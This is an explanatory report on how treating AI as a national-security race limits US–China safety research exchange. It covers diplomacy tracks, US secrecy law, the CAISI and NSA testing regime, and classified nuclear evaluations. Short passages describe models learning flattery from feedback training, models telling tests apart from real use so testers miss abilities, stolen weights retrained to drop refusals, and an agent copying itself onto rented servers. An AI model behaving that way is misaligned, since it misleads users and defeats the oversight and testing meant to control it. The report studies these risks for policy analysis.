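# Securitization of AI and the loss of international safety research exchange

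## What safety research exchange is and how it travels

Safety research exchange is the sharing between countries of knowledge about how to make AI systems safe and how to test whether they are. It happens when engineers in Beijing read a paper from California, when a researcher moves from Shanghai to Toronto, or when two governments' laboratories test the same model. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for people who organise meetings on the subject, singled out exchange between the United States and China as especially valuable. Both countries are among the leaders in building powerful systems, and their relations are so strained that sharing is unlikely to start on its own.

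Securitization is the process by which leaders establish an issue as a threat to national survival and so justify exceptional measures. Once AI has that status, a government may classify research, refuse visas or break off talks, and each of these steps cuts off one way that safety knowledge travels between countries.

### Frontier AI, alignment research and evaluation

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write code, answer medical questions and translate a contract, whereas older systems did a single job. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, including China, uses the term in much the same way. Researchers from two Chinese institutions and the University of Cambridge led *Frontier AI Safety and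 Governance 2026* (2026) for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference. Its definition is somewhat wider and includes models that lead in one specialised field, as well as robots and other systems built on such models. It sets no threshold of size or computing power, because the frontier moves as the technology does. If a law restricts "frontier" research, a model it covers this year may therefore be ordinary the next.

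Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. One widely used method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The developer has a model produce several answers to the same question, and people mark the ones they prefer. Those preferences become a reward signal, and training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make answers of the preferred kind more likely. But the preferences are only a proxy for what the developer wants. If the raters tend to like agreement, the model may learn to flatter its users. Much alignment research consists of finding and closing such gaps between what the developer meant and what the training rewarded.

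Evaluation is the testing of a model for dangerous abilities or unsafe behaviour. For example, an uplift study can test whether a chatbot could help an amateur produce a dangerous virus. Testers give one group of people a relevant task and access to the model, and give a comparable group the same task with only the internet. The model's uplift is the difference in how well the two groups do. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

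An evaluation result is of little use to a foreign laboratory that does not know how the testers got it. The same model can look safe or dangerous depending on how the testers classify risks, which questions they ask and how hard they try to make it misbehave. The World Internet Conference bases its call for joint evaluations on this point. Testing a model without its safeguards also measures something different from testing it with them. According to Bengio and colleagues, some models now distinguish a test from real use, so testers may miss a dangerous ability.

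### Why one country's failure can harm another

Criminals already use AI in cyberattacks, and in 2025 an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human oversight) placed in the top 5% of teams in a major cybersecurity competition, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. If a developer in one country trains a model that is good at finding software flaws but guards it badly, a thief could copy the files containing its weights, which are the core of the model. The thief could then run the model on other machines, where the developer can't monitor it or switch it off, and retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. Banks and hospitals in a rival country run much of the same software as those in the developer's country, so attackers could use the flaws the model finds against both countries.

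The model might also escape without being stolen. Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" to mean that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. An agent that copied itself onto rented servers could keep attacking networks in any country with an internet connection. This is more speculative than theft, and the World Internet Conference concedes that the conditions that could trigger such a catastrophe remain poorly understood.

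A government that finds its power grid under attack from servers in a rival country may not have long to work out whether anyone ordered the attack. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warned in May 2026 that one side could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Her warning appears in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article on Chinese opinion.

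Theft, escape and misread accidents can cross borders, so each country's safety depends partly on how well the other secures and tests its models. Each therefore has a selfish reason to want the other to do this well. Some other failures stay local. For example, a medical chatbot that gives bad advice in Chengdu harms patients there.

### Four routes across a border

Open publication reaches the most people, and it is the only route that carries knowledge to people the sender has never heard of. Once a paper or a set of test questions is online, strangers can use it without meeting the authors or asking permission, and they can check the work by repeating it. In May 2026, for example, as President Trump arrived in Beijing, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, published an essay on relations with the United States.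 *China-US launch AI dialogue* records that the essay cited the International AI Safety Report in arguing that managing the risks of general-purpose AI had become a global issue.

A paper leaves out much of what its authors know, and much of the rest spreads only when people travel. Scholars call this tacit knowledge, which *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) defines as the unwritten insight that someone needs to carry out a well-defined task. Individuals hold this knowledge, and newcomers acquire it by working beside someone more experienced. In an evaluation, it would include knowing how to prompt a model so that it shows its full ability, or how to recognise that a low score came from a broken tool rather than a weak model. Without that judgement, a reader may follow every step of a written protocol and still get the wrong answer.

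Reports of failed methods often travel in the same way. *Hivemind* (2026), a paper on knowledge sharing inside organisations, includes awareness of past failures in the knowledge that staff do not write down. Much of the know-how in fusion research exists only in the minds of a few experts, and *Accelerating the Fusion Workforce* (2025) warns that repeated mistakes can delay a new device by months or years. These works do not study AI safety, and a failed training run is cheaper to repeat than a failed reactor, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, a safety team could lose six months on a method that a foreign team has already abandoned. People can write some of this knowledge down, and fusion researchers have programmes for doing so, but someone has to know that it is worth writing.

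Through joint projects and joint testing, teams can also exchange unpublished results, and results they can compare because they ran the same test under the same conditions. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) examines what the British and American state testing bodies, then both known as AI safety institutes, could share with their counterparts abroad. Sharing unpolished early findings would build trust and spare others from duplicating the work, but it might leak research on making models more capable. Detailed test methods would let more countries run their own evaluations, but someone who wanted to misuse the methods could learn from them how to draw out the dangerous ability being tested for.

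Institutions that work together can also tell each other about near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. Companies and governments have reasons to keep these quiet. The World Internet Conference assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. If most countries lack a settled way to collect such reports, they have few to share with other countries.

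Talks carry less technical detail than any other route, partly by design. Guest and colleagues suggest that organisers set guidelines against sharing technical specifics, since participants might otherwise spread knowledge of how to build more powerful systems. Participants come away with a sense of what the other side fears and what it might be willing to do. If they then publish a joint account of the meeting, each side knows that the other is worried, and knows that the other knows it. This could help to prevent American and Chinese developers from both leaving out a safety measure because each expects the other to do so. A published research paper does not solve that problem, because readers cannot learn from it whether a rival will act on it.

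### Track I, Track 1.5 and Track II

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. In Track I, governments negotiate official agreements (United States Institute of Peace, *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy*). The dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's word for AI, is a Track I dialogue. The United States and China agreed to it in September 2026, along with a direct line for serious AI incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

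Track 1.5 dialogues bring officials and private experts together. The officials attend in what *Track 2 Dialogues* (Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar, 2023) calls a quasi-official capacity, meaning that they know their government's thinking but are not there to negotiate for it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) gives the example of an American–Chinese dialogue on nuclear weapons that included think tank experts, retired officials, and serving government and military officials.

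Track II is for private experts only, such as academics, and the groups are small, typically 15 to 20 people. Participants may have close professional contacts in government, but they speak for themselves. Many meetings keep who said what confidential, which makes it easier to voice tentative ideas. The drawback is that participants cannot commit a government to anything.

Even in private exchanges, Guest and colleagues expect participants from Chinese institutions to have closer ties to their government, on average, than American participants have to theirs. That may limit what the Chinese participants can say and affect how the Americans interpret it. The Pugwash Conferences, which brought Soviet and Western scientists together during the Cold War, had a similar imbalance.

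Some Track II meetings aim to produce proposals that governments can take up, and others mainly to build trust. Fisher and colleagues cite a survey of more than 100 USIP-funded dialogue projects, in which over 30% aimed to produce proposals and more than half focused on relationships. Those projects dealt with violent conflicts, where trust may be needed more than it is among computer scientists. Unofficial talks sometimes become official, as did the Track II discussions that led to the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization.

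### Timeline, November 2023 to December 2026

The summit dates come from Bengio and colleagues' review, except India's, which comes from *International AI Safety Report 2026*, BISI's briefing on that review. The last two entries rely on AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

- **November 2023:** AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, United Kingdom
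- **May 2024:** AI summit in Seoul; first US–China government dialogue on AI
- **Late 2024:** US–China agreement on human control over nuclear weapons
- **January 2025:** first International AI Safety Report
- **February 2025:** AI summit in Paris
- **3 February 2026:** second International AI Safety Report
- **16–20 February 2026:** AI Impact Summit in India
- **13–15 May 2026:** Trump's visit to Beijing; agreement to resume government talks on AI
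- **6–7 July 2026:** United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva
- **25 September 2026:** White House announcement, after a Trump–Xi summit in Washington, of the Super Intelligence Dialogue and the incident channel
- **19 November 2026:** Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen
- **Mid-December 2026:** Trump–Xi meeting planned for the G20 summit in Miami

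## How the race framing makes AI a national security matter

Governments deal with most technologies through ordinary politics, in which officials weigh benefits against drawbacks, companies lobby and legislators compromise. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, argues that an issue leaves ordinary politics and comes to be treated as a matter of survival only when someone makes the case that it is one and others accept it. Race framing, which describes AI development as a contest between nations that one side must win, is one way to make that case for AI.

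### From a claim to an exceptional measure

Securitization begins when a securitizing actor, a person or body with enough authority to get a hearing, claims that something threatens the survival of a referent object, the theory's term for whatever needs protection. The actor then calls for exceptional measures, such as secrecy or emergency powers, that break the usual rules. An audience accepts or rejects the claim. It may be a parliament, the public or a handful of senior officials, depending on whose consent the measures require. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) stress in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* that acceptance by the audience proves only that the portrayal was persuasive, not that the danger is real.

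On 19 November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a well-known attempt to securitize AI in its annual report to Congress. The Commission's mandate is to investigate how trade and economic relations with China affect national security, according to its *2024 Executive Summary* (2024). MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the first of the report's 32 recommendations was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at least as good as people at every mental task. The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs.

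In the theory's terms, the Commission was the actor and Congress the audience. The referent object was the security of the United States, and the threat was that China might reach AGI first. The exceptional measure was a crash programme that would involve the Pentagon. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. He also advised the chief executive of Palantir, a software company with large military contracts. Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that he later became an Under Secretary of State.

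The order President Trump signed in November 2025 for the Genesis Mission describes the race for AI dominance as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It makes the same comparison as the Commission, but for a programme with a different aim, speeding up science with AI. The Energy Department leads the mission, and the website of NETL, one of the department's laboratories, gives the goal as doubling the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. The order set no defined budget, Scientific American noted, and it came amid deep cuts to federal research grants. It is unclear whether the Commission's report influenced the order.

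Officials who agree that there is a race can draw opposite conclusions from it. Biden's advisers feared that China would reach AGI first, so they restricted its access to advanced chips. Trump's AI adviser David Sacks held that America wins if the world runs on American technology, which is a reason to sell chips. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had the tagline *Winning the Race*. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) recounts that around the same time, the administration decided to resume sales of certain Nvidia chips to China, which annoyed national security experts in Washington. It later allowed exports of the more capable H200 chip under certain conditions. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung take this loosening as a sign that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race.

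In a later refinement of securitization theory, officials can make something a security matter without a speech, simply by handling it as one. For example, if a licensing office started sending every application that mentions AI to a security reviewer, a foreign researcher could wait six months for an answer even though nobody had told the public that AI threatens the nation. In the United States, the Department of Homeland Security already works on AI through its office for countering weapons of mass destruction and its cybersecurity agency. Such arrangements may outlast the rhetoric that produced them, since staff keep applying a procedure until someone tells them to stop.

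AI has real military and cyber uses, and officials may be talking about security because of those uses rather than the race framing. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, note that AI speeds up military decisions and is a potent tool for breaking into computer systems, including those that control nuclear weapons. Some analysts fear that it could one day find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, although the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures would defeat even a superintelligence.

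AI's military uses explain why defence ministries care about it, but they do not settle what a government should do. If a laboratory discovers that its model can attack the software of power grids, the government could classify the finding, require every developer to test for the same ability, or warn other countries that run the same software. The choice depends on whether officials think the main danger is a rival country, the model, or criminals who might get hold of it. The race framing also implies that coming second would be a disaster, which is a much stronger claim than that AI is useful to armies and needs separate evidence.

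### Threats, risks and ordinary politics

A danger can also be serious without an enemy behind it. Scholars of climate policy separate a logic of threat, which points to a danger that could destroy something, from a logic of risk, which looks at conditions that might lead to harm. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells took over this distinction for AI:

| | Threat logic | Risk logic | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
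| The problem | Direct harm to something valued, often from a named adversary | Conditions that could lead to harm | An issue that government can manage |
| The aim | Defend against the threat | Build resilience and improve oversight | Get the best balance with other goals |
| What becomes acceptable | Secrecy and unconstrained action | Precautions and safety margins | Trade-offs |

They then looked for these logics in 25 American texts from government bodies, technical organisations and experts, and the press. They marked passages with 30 codes, such as "adversary" or "regulation", taking the first codes from the theory and adding others after a first reading. They counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together. "Security" appeared 1,367 times, "risk" 1,135, "militarization" 575, "regulation" 457, "threat" 383 and "adversary" 255.

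In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, "regulation" made up 20.32% of the codings and "militarization" 1.60%. In a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, the shares were 3.34% and 10.67%, and the report mentioned China 696 times. The authors suggest that a body's mandate shapes how it talks about AI. That is plausible, but it limits what can be concluded from the numbers, because one would expect a national security commission to write about the armed forces. The texts with a threat logic also came mostly from Trump's first term and those with a risk logic mostly from Biden's term, so party may matter as much as mandate. The authors call the evidence on this inconclusive.

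Public documents also don't always show what officials think. Biden's order reads like a plan for managing risk, but *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Axios reporters, who recalled in January 2025 that his senior officials had been far blunter in private. According to Axios, the officials worried about ethics, misinformation and lost jobs, but judged every move by whether it would keep China from getting ahead. If Axios is right, counting words in the order would misclassify the administration.

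In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, Paul Triolo writes that policymakers in 2021 and 2022 worried about the misuse of advanced AI in general. Their concern then narrowed to China, which they feared might misuse AI and might also reach AGI first. This shift from risk to threat affects safety research exchange, because people who worry about misuse by anyone have a reason to share safeguards with Chinese laboratories, but sharing them looks like helping an adversary once China itself is seen as the danger.

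### Protecting the nation or protecting humanity

Others who call AI a threat to survival mean the survival of everyone. Buzan and Wæver call this macrosecuritization, because the referent object is larger than a nation. Most of the scientific and technical texts that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied were of this kind. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, declared in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings, also warned of catastrophic risks to humanity, but they proposed international governance and joint research and did not call for emergency powers.

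Appeals of this sort have a poor record. In a 2023 dissertation at the University of Toronto, Nathan Sears compared attempts to rally states against dangers to humanity, from nuclear weapons to biodiversity loss. He uses the term "macrosecuritization failure" for cases where someone with a reasonable claim to authority warns of such a danger and proposes a solution, but states do too little to remove it. He attributes these failures mainly to rivalry between the great powers, which each put their own strength ahead of reducing the common danger once they see an issue in terms of national survival. Buzan and Wæver suggest that people so often put the nation first because its rivals give them a sense of who they are, whereas humanity as a whole has nobody to compare itself with.

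The atomic bomb is the standard example. After 1945 leading scientists and many politicians called for international control of atomic energy. Harry Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. The American proposal of 1946, the Baruch Plan, failed in part because the United States already had the bomb and the Soviet Union would not give up its own programme first. By the time most people understood the danger, both states had built their defences around the weapons and could not easily give them up. Rendall and colleagues draw on Rendall's history of the bomb to argue that this persists because governments have seen no nuclear war so far and act as if deterrence will work forever, although it is almost certain to fail over a long enough period. The chance of failure in any single year looks small, so each government can leave the problem to the next.

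Sears also found partial successes, including the ozone hole and biological weapons. The biological weapons case complicates his argument, because states gave up their programmes for reasons of national security and only later negotiated a treaty. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells therefore argue that a government can protect everyone while thinking only of its own security. For example, if the United States made its AI companies guard their model weights against Chinese theft, the weights would also be harder for terrorists to steal. Requiring firms to screen orders for dangerous DNA would have a similar effect. But a government that expects a rival to gain an unbeatable lead might attack the rival's data centres.

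The effect on safety research exchange depends heavily on which measure a government picks. Restricting access to model weights hinders foreign safety researchers fairly little, because they can often learn from a published method and try it on a model of their own. If the government also restricts the method, they lose access to that too.

### "Safety" in American, European and Chinese policy

Governments that all treat AI as a security matter may still have different things in mind. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, examined official texts of 2023 to 2025 from the European Union, the United States and China. They included the EU's AI Act, Biden's executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. The two researchers moved a window of 15 words along each text and recorded which words fell inside it together. Common words turn up near almost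 everything, so they scored each pair by normalised pointwise mutual information, or NPMI:

NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) · P(y))] ÷ −log₂ P(x, y)

P(x) is the share of windows that contain the word x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. A score of 0 means the two words appear together as often as expected by chance, and a score of 1 means they appear only together.

In the European texts, the closest neighbour of "safety" was "health" (0.517). In the American texts, it was "robustness" (0.383), followed by "reliability" (0.342). The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and its closest neighbour was "stability" (0.242). Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to make reliable, and China as infrastructure that the state must keep stable. They argue that the three governments use the same words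 for such different things that technical adjustments cannot align their rules.

The American finding rests on very little evidence. "Robustness" and "reliability" each seem to occur only once in all the American texts, because a word that occurs once falls into 15 successive windows, and Guo and Zhang count 15 windows for each. The other results are firmer: "stability" fills 135 windows, which suggests about nine uses, and "health" fills 975. Even so, the second-closest neighbour of *anquan* is "evaluation", at 0.226, which an American safety researcher would easily recognise as part of the subject. The practical danger is perhaps more modest than the paper suggests. An American official may come to a meeting on AI safety to discuss tests for biological weapons, and find that the Chinese side also counts the control of online content as part of AI safety.

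AI became a security issue in China for domestic as well as foreign reasons. Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, argues that the central government securitizes AI to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Old anxieties about technological backwardness and the party's concern for its hold on power make the message more persuasive. Zeng also warns that the message could turn China's AI sector inward and damage an industry that the government wants to lead the world.

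Chinese and American fears about AI reinforce each other. Political scientists call it a security dilemma when the steps one state takes to feel safer make another feel less safe, so that it responds in kind. Zeng (2025) describes one over chatbots in *ChatGPT as a security threat*. ChatGPT's success made Beijing fear both falling behind and losing control of political ideas at home, so it regulated generative AI and pushed Chinese developers to improve. Washington became alarmed in turn when the Chinese company DeepSeek produced a strong model.

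### Who built the race framing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, argues that people and organisations associated with the United States largely built the race framing. In a 2026 paper, whose findings one co-author set out in an article for Transformer, he and three others trace how technology companies promoted this framing. They date American fears of losing a race to 2017, when China's State Council announced that it wanted the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That same year, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

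In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that rules on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors pull ahead. Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, and both won large defence contracts. In 2024 opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests of powerful models said it would "let China take the lead on AI". In its advice on the Trump administration's AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and tied every request to China, including one for looser copyright rules.

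*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) uses "AI nationalism" for a belief that recurred in Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, that American companies are doing necessary work that promotes the country's values and interests. The AI Now Institute, a research group that criticizes the industry, considers the arms-race framing a critical asset for American AI firms because it wins them government patronage. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must drop safety oversight to win the race. He finds that companies and officials in both the United States and China use this argument.

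The Transformer account calls for some caution because its writer is summarising a paper they co-wrote with Transformer's editor and others. Transformer also discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, paid for some of the think tank work that seems to have shaped Biden's policy towards China. More importantly, a company can profit from a true claim, so Palantir's contracts are a reason to check what its executives say about China, but they are not evidence that China is behind or uninterested.

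The disagreement is also fairly narrow. Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes the story that China is racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting global dominance. He can do so without denying that the two countries compete in AI, which would be hard to deny given Beijing's 2017 plan. He also thinks there is a real race to AGI, but mostly among American companies. Determining whether China has joined that race requires evidence about Chinese behaviour, which the history of American lobbying does not provide.

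Yet the race framing can affect how countries behave. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the US released its AI Action Plan, which opens with a line about a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant said that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Rendall and colleagues fear that a country that is not racing may start once it believes its rival is.

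### The case for an American lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest case for racing on grounds of safety in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI systems to take over AI research, sharply speeding up progress and producing superintelligence soon after AGI. Whoever had it first would gain such a large military advantage that even nuclear weapons would not deter them. He was sure that the Chinese Communist Party would eventually see this and try to catch up, if necessary by stealing the weights of American models. He argued that a dictatorship with superintelligence might never fall, and wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake."

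In this argument, a lead also makes caution possible. If two countries are level, neither dares to stop for a safety problem, because the other might not. A country that is well ahead can use some of its lead for alignment research and still be first. Aschenbrenner thought that alignment was solvable, possibly within months. The United States could then use its stronger position to offer other countries a share of the benefits and an international safety regime. He did not expect a pause to work and discussed the idea only briefly.

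Shortly after the essay appeared, he started a fund that invests in energy companies, chips and data centres, and it now manages more than $1.5 billion. The point about motives applies to him as well as to Palantir, and the argument deserves an answer on its merits.

Rendall and colleagues doubt several steps in this argument. China might attack before the United States got far enough ahead, since a nuclear power that expected to lose its deterrent would have little reason to wait. An American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator in the United States as well as contain one abroad. The US government would also have to want a safety regime when the time came, and they see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether a superintelligence would be properly aligned. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, whose work they draw on, argue that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating.

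The weakest step may be the assumption that the country in the lead will slow down and give up some of its advantage. Once leaders have told the public and themselves that survival depends on supremacy, they will find it hard to give any of it up. American scientists kept building the atomic bomb after it became clear that Germany would not have one. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles when it was behind. A government that cannot tell how far ahead it is will rarely feel safe enough to slow down. Sears's history also suggests this, and Aschenbrenner's essay has the features that Sears associates with failure. The essay mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times, and it treats China as the main source of the threat.

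The size of any possible lead also matters. Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. If alignment takes a few months, as Aschenbrenner hoped, even a small lead might be enough, but if it takes many years, a lead of this size would be too short and the United States would need some form of restraint from China anyway. Aschenbrenner could reply that leads vanish quickly because American laboratories guard their secrets badly, a view that led him to propose that they work under government security.

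## How frontier AI work moves behind classification and secrecy

Aschenbrenner's proposal to put AI laboratories under government security would require more legal power than the US government ordinarily has over private research. Companies do most frontier AI work with their own money and staff, while American secrecy law mainly covers what the government owns or makes. Safety work usually becomes secret because a company lets officials test its model under secret conditions or decides not to publish the work.

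### What American law can make secret

Classification legally restricts information to people with government clearance. President Obama's Executive Order 13526 of 2009 set out the modern rules. An official may classify information only if the government owns it, produced it, had it produced or controls it. The information must also fall into one of eight categories, which include cryptology, weapons of mass destruction and scientific matters relating to national security. The official must also be able to describe the damage that disclosure could cause.

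Suppose an engineer at an AI company discovers a training method that makes models much better at finding software flaws. An official who thinks the method is dangerous can't simply classify it, because it belongs to the company. The official could classify it if the engineer had worked under a Pentagon contract, and any part of the work that drew on classified government information would already be classified.

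The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines "restricted data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of materials such as plutonium, and the use of those materials to produce energy, unless the government has declassified the data. The definition applies no matter who owns the data, so lawyers call such data "born secret". A physicist who works out a bomb design alone at home has produced restricted data. In 1979 the government used the act to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, although its author had no access to classified material. A judge granted a temporary ban, but the government dropped the case once others had published similar material, so no higher court decided whether the act can silence private citizens in this way. On the same reading, a bomb design that a chatbot produced would also be restricted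 data, but research on alignment or on a model's hacking ability would not.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also lets the US government impose secrecy on private inventors. If a defence agency believes that disclosing an invention would harm national security, the Patent Office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret, for renewable periods of up to a year. In 1978 the office issued such an order to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had designed an encryption device, but lifted it within months after protests. The process starts with a patent application, however, and a laboratory with a new way of testing models will normally publish it or keep it to itself without applying for a patent.

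Most AI safety research outside the nuclear field therefore falls outside all three laws if a company does it alone. Export controls, a separate power, do bind private firms directly.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in late 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's technical standards agency. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release, and to work with it on ways to test them and reduce their risks. The institute and its British counterpart then tested models from both companies and published the results.

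In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Much of the testing work carried over. The department directed CAISI to make voluntary agreements with developers and to lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks, with a focus on "demonstrable" ones such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also directed CAISI to assess foreign AI systems for hidden backdoors and malign influence, track the state of international competition, and defend American companies against what the department considered burdensome regulation abroad.

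CAISI has since published evaluations of Chinese models. It reportedly concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the best American models, according to *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a Geopolitechs newsletter article by a participant in unofficial talks between the two countries. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing on the planned government dialogue, calls CAISI indispensable for any serious discussion of model evaluation. It also considers CAISI an awkward diplomatic partner, because its expertise is tied to sometimes politicised assessments of Chinese companies.

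OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI now have voluntary arrangements that let CAISI evaluate their advanced models, but CAISI cannot block a release. It also has little protection from politics. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that the Asia Society cites, administration officials told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluation reports while they implemented a new executive order. If so, the government suspended its main public source of test results without classifying anything.

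### A cyber evaluation under the June 2026 order

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. Two months earlier, Anthropic had previewed Claude Mythos, a model that it said had found thousands of software vulnerabilities and could work out how to exploit them. The order sets up a way for the government to examine such models before release.

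A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as a "covered frontier model". The answer depends on classified tests of how good the model is at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications and protects American ones, sets the threshold and decides which models cross it. The director must consult other officials but makes the final decision.

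If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The limit was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to a Politico report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026). Under the plan described in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), officials keep submitted models in high-security environments and log who uses them. The government and the developer then choose the trusted partners together, so that partners such as critical infrastructure operators can look for flaws in their own systems before attackers do.

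The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence or approval for publishing or releasing a model. A developer can therefore still run its own cyber tests and publish the results. It presumably cannot publish the government's test questions, or scores that would reveal them. The arrangement leaves outsiders with this:

| Information | Status | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
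| Benchmark and threshold | Classified | Officials, and developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
| Text of the voluntary framework | Unclassified but unpublished | Participating companies |
| Criteria for trusted partners | Unpublished | Unclear |
| A developer's own tests | Up to the developer | Anyone, if the developer publishes them |

Much of this secrecy is discretionary. The order required officials to classify the benchmark but not the framework, which sets out how companies submit models and which observers had expected to read. A White House official told Axios that although some things are unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). In early August the administration showed the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies, which agreed to it,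 according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Smaller laboratories had to guess whether it would affect them. Later that month the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026).

The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By then Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, had sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The government quickly released 132 pages, but they revealed very little, as the AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) complained in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The White House cyber office later declined to hand over key documents despite a September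 agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Foreign testers are in much the same position as the American public. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted that allied governments outside the process do not know how Washington will apply its policy, and nobody has said whether any of them could become trusted partners. A British or Japanese institute that tests the same model can't compare its result with the NSA's because it doesn't know the questions or the pass mark.

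Some benefits of the testing may still reach people abroad. The order creates a clearinghouse where agencies and companies check software vulnerabilities and distribute patches. If a model finds a flaw in a widely used program and the maker fixes it, users in Shanghai can install the same update as users in Chicago. But the update doesn't reveal how the tester got the model to find the flaw, which a Chinese laboratory would need to know to test its own models for the same ability.

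### Nuclear and biological tests

Testing AI models for nuclear risks was secret long before the June order. Secrecy is hard to avoid because an examiner must know the right answer to judge whether a chatbot has given useful advice on building a bomb, and that answer is restricted data. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the American nuclear arsenal, has therefore assessed Anthropic's models with the national laboratories in a Top Secret environment since April 2024. At the time of its briefing, the Asia Society knew of no other part of the government that had regularly run classified evaluations of frontier models.

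A secret programme can produce safeguards that other companies can use, even when the test results behind them cannot be shared. NNSA and Anthropic's work produced a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about reactors. By Anthropic's account, NNSA supplied a list of warning signs at a level of secrecy that let the company's engineers see it, and they used it to write artificial conversations for developing and testing the classifier. Anthropic is sharing the method with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

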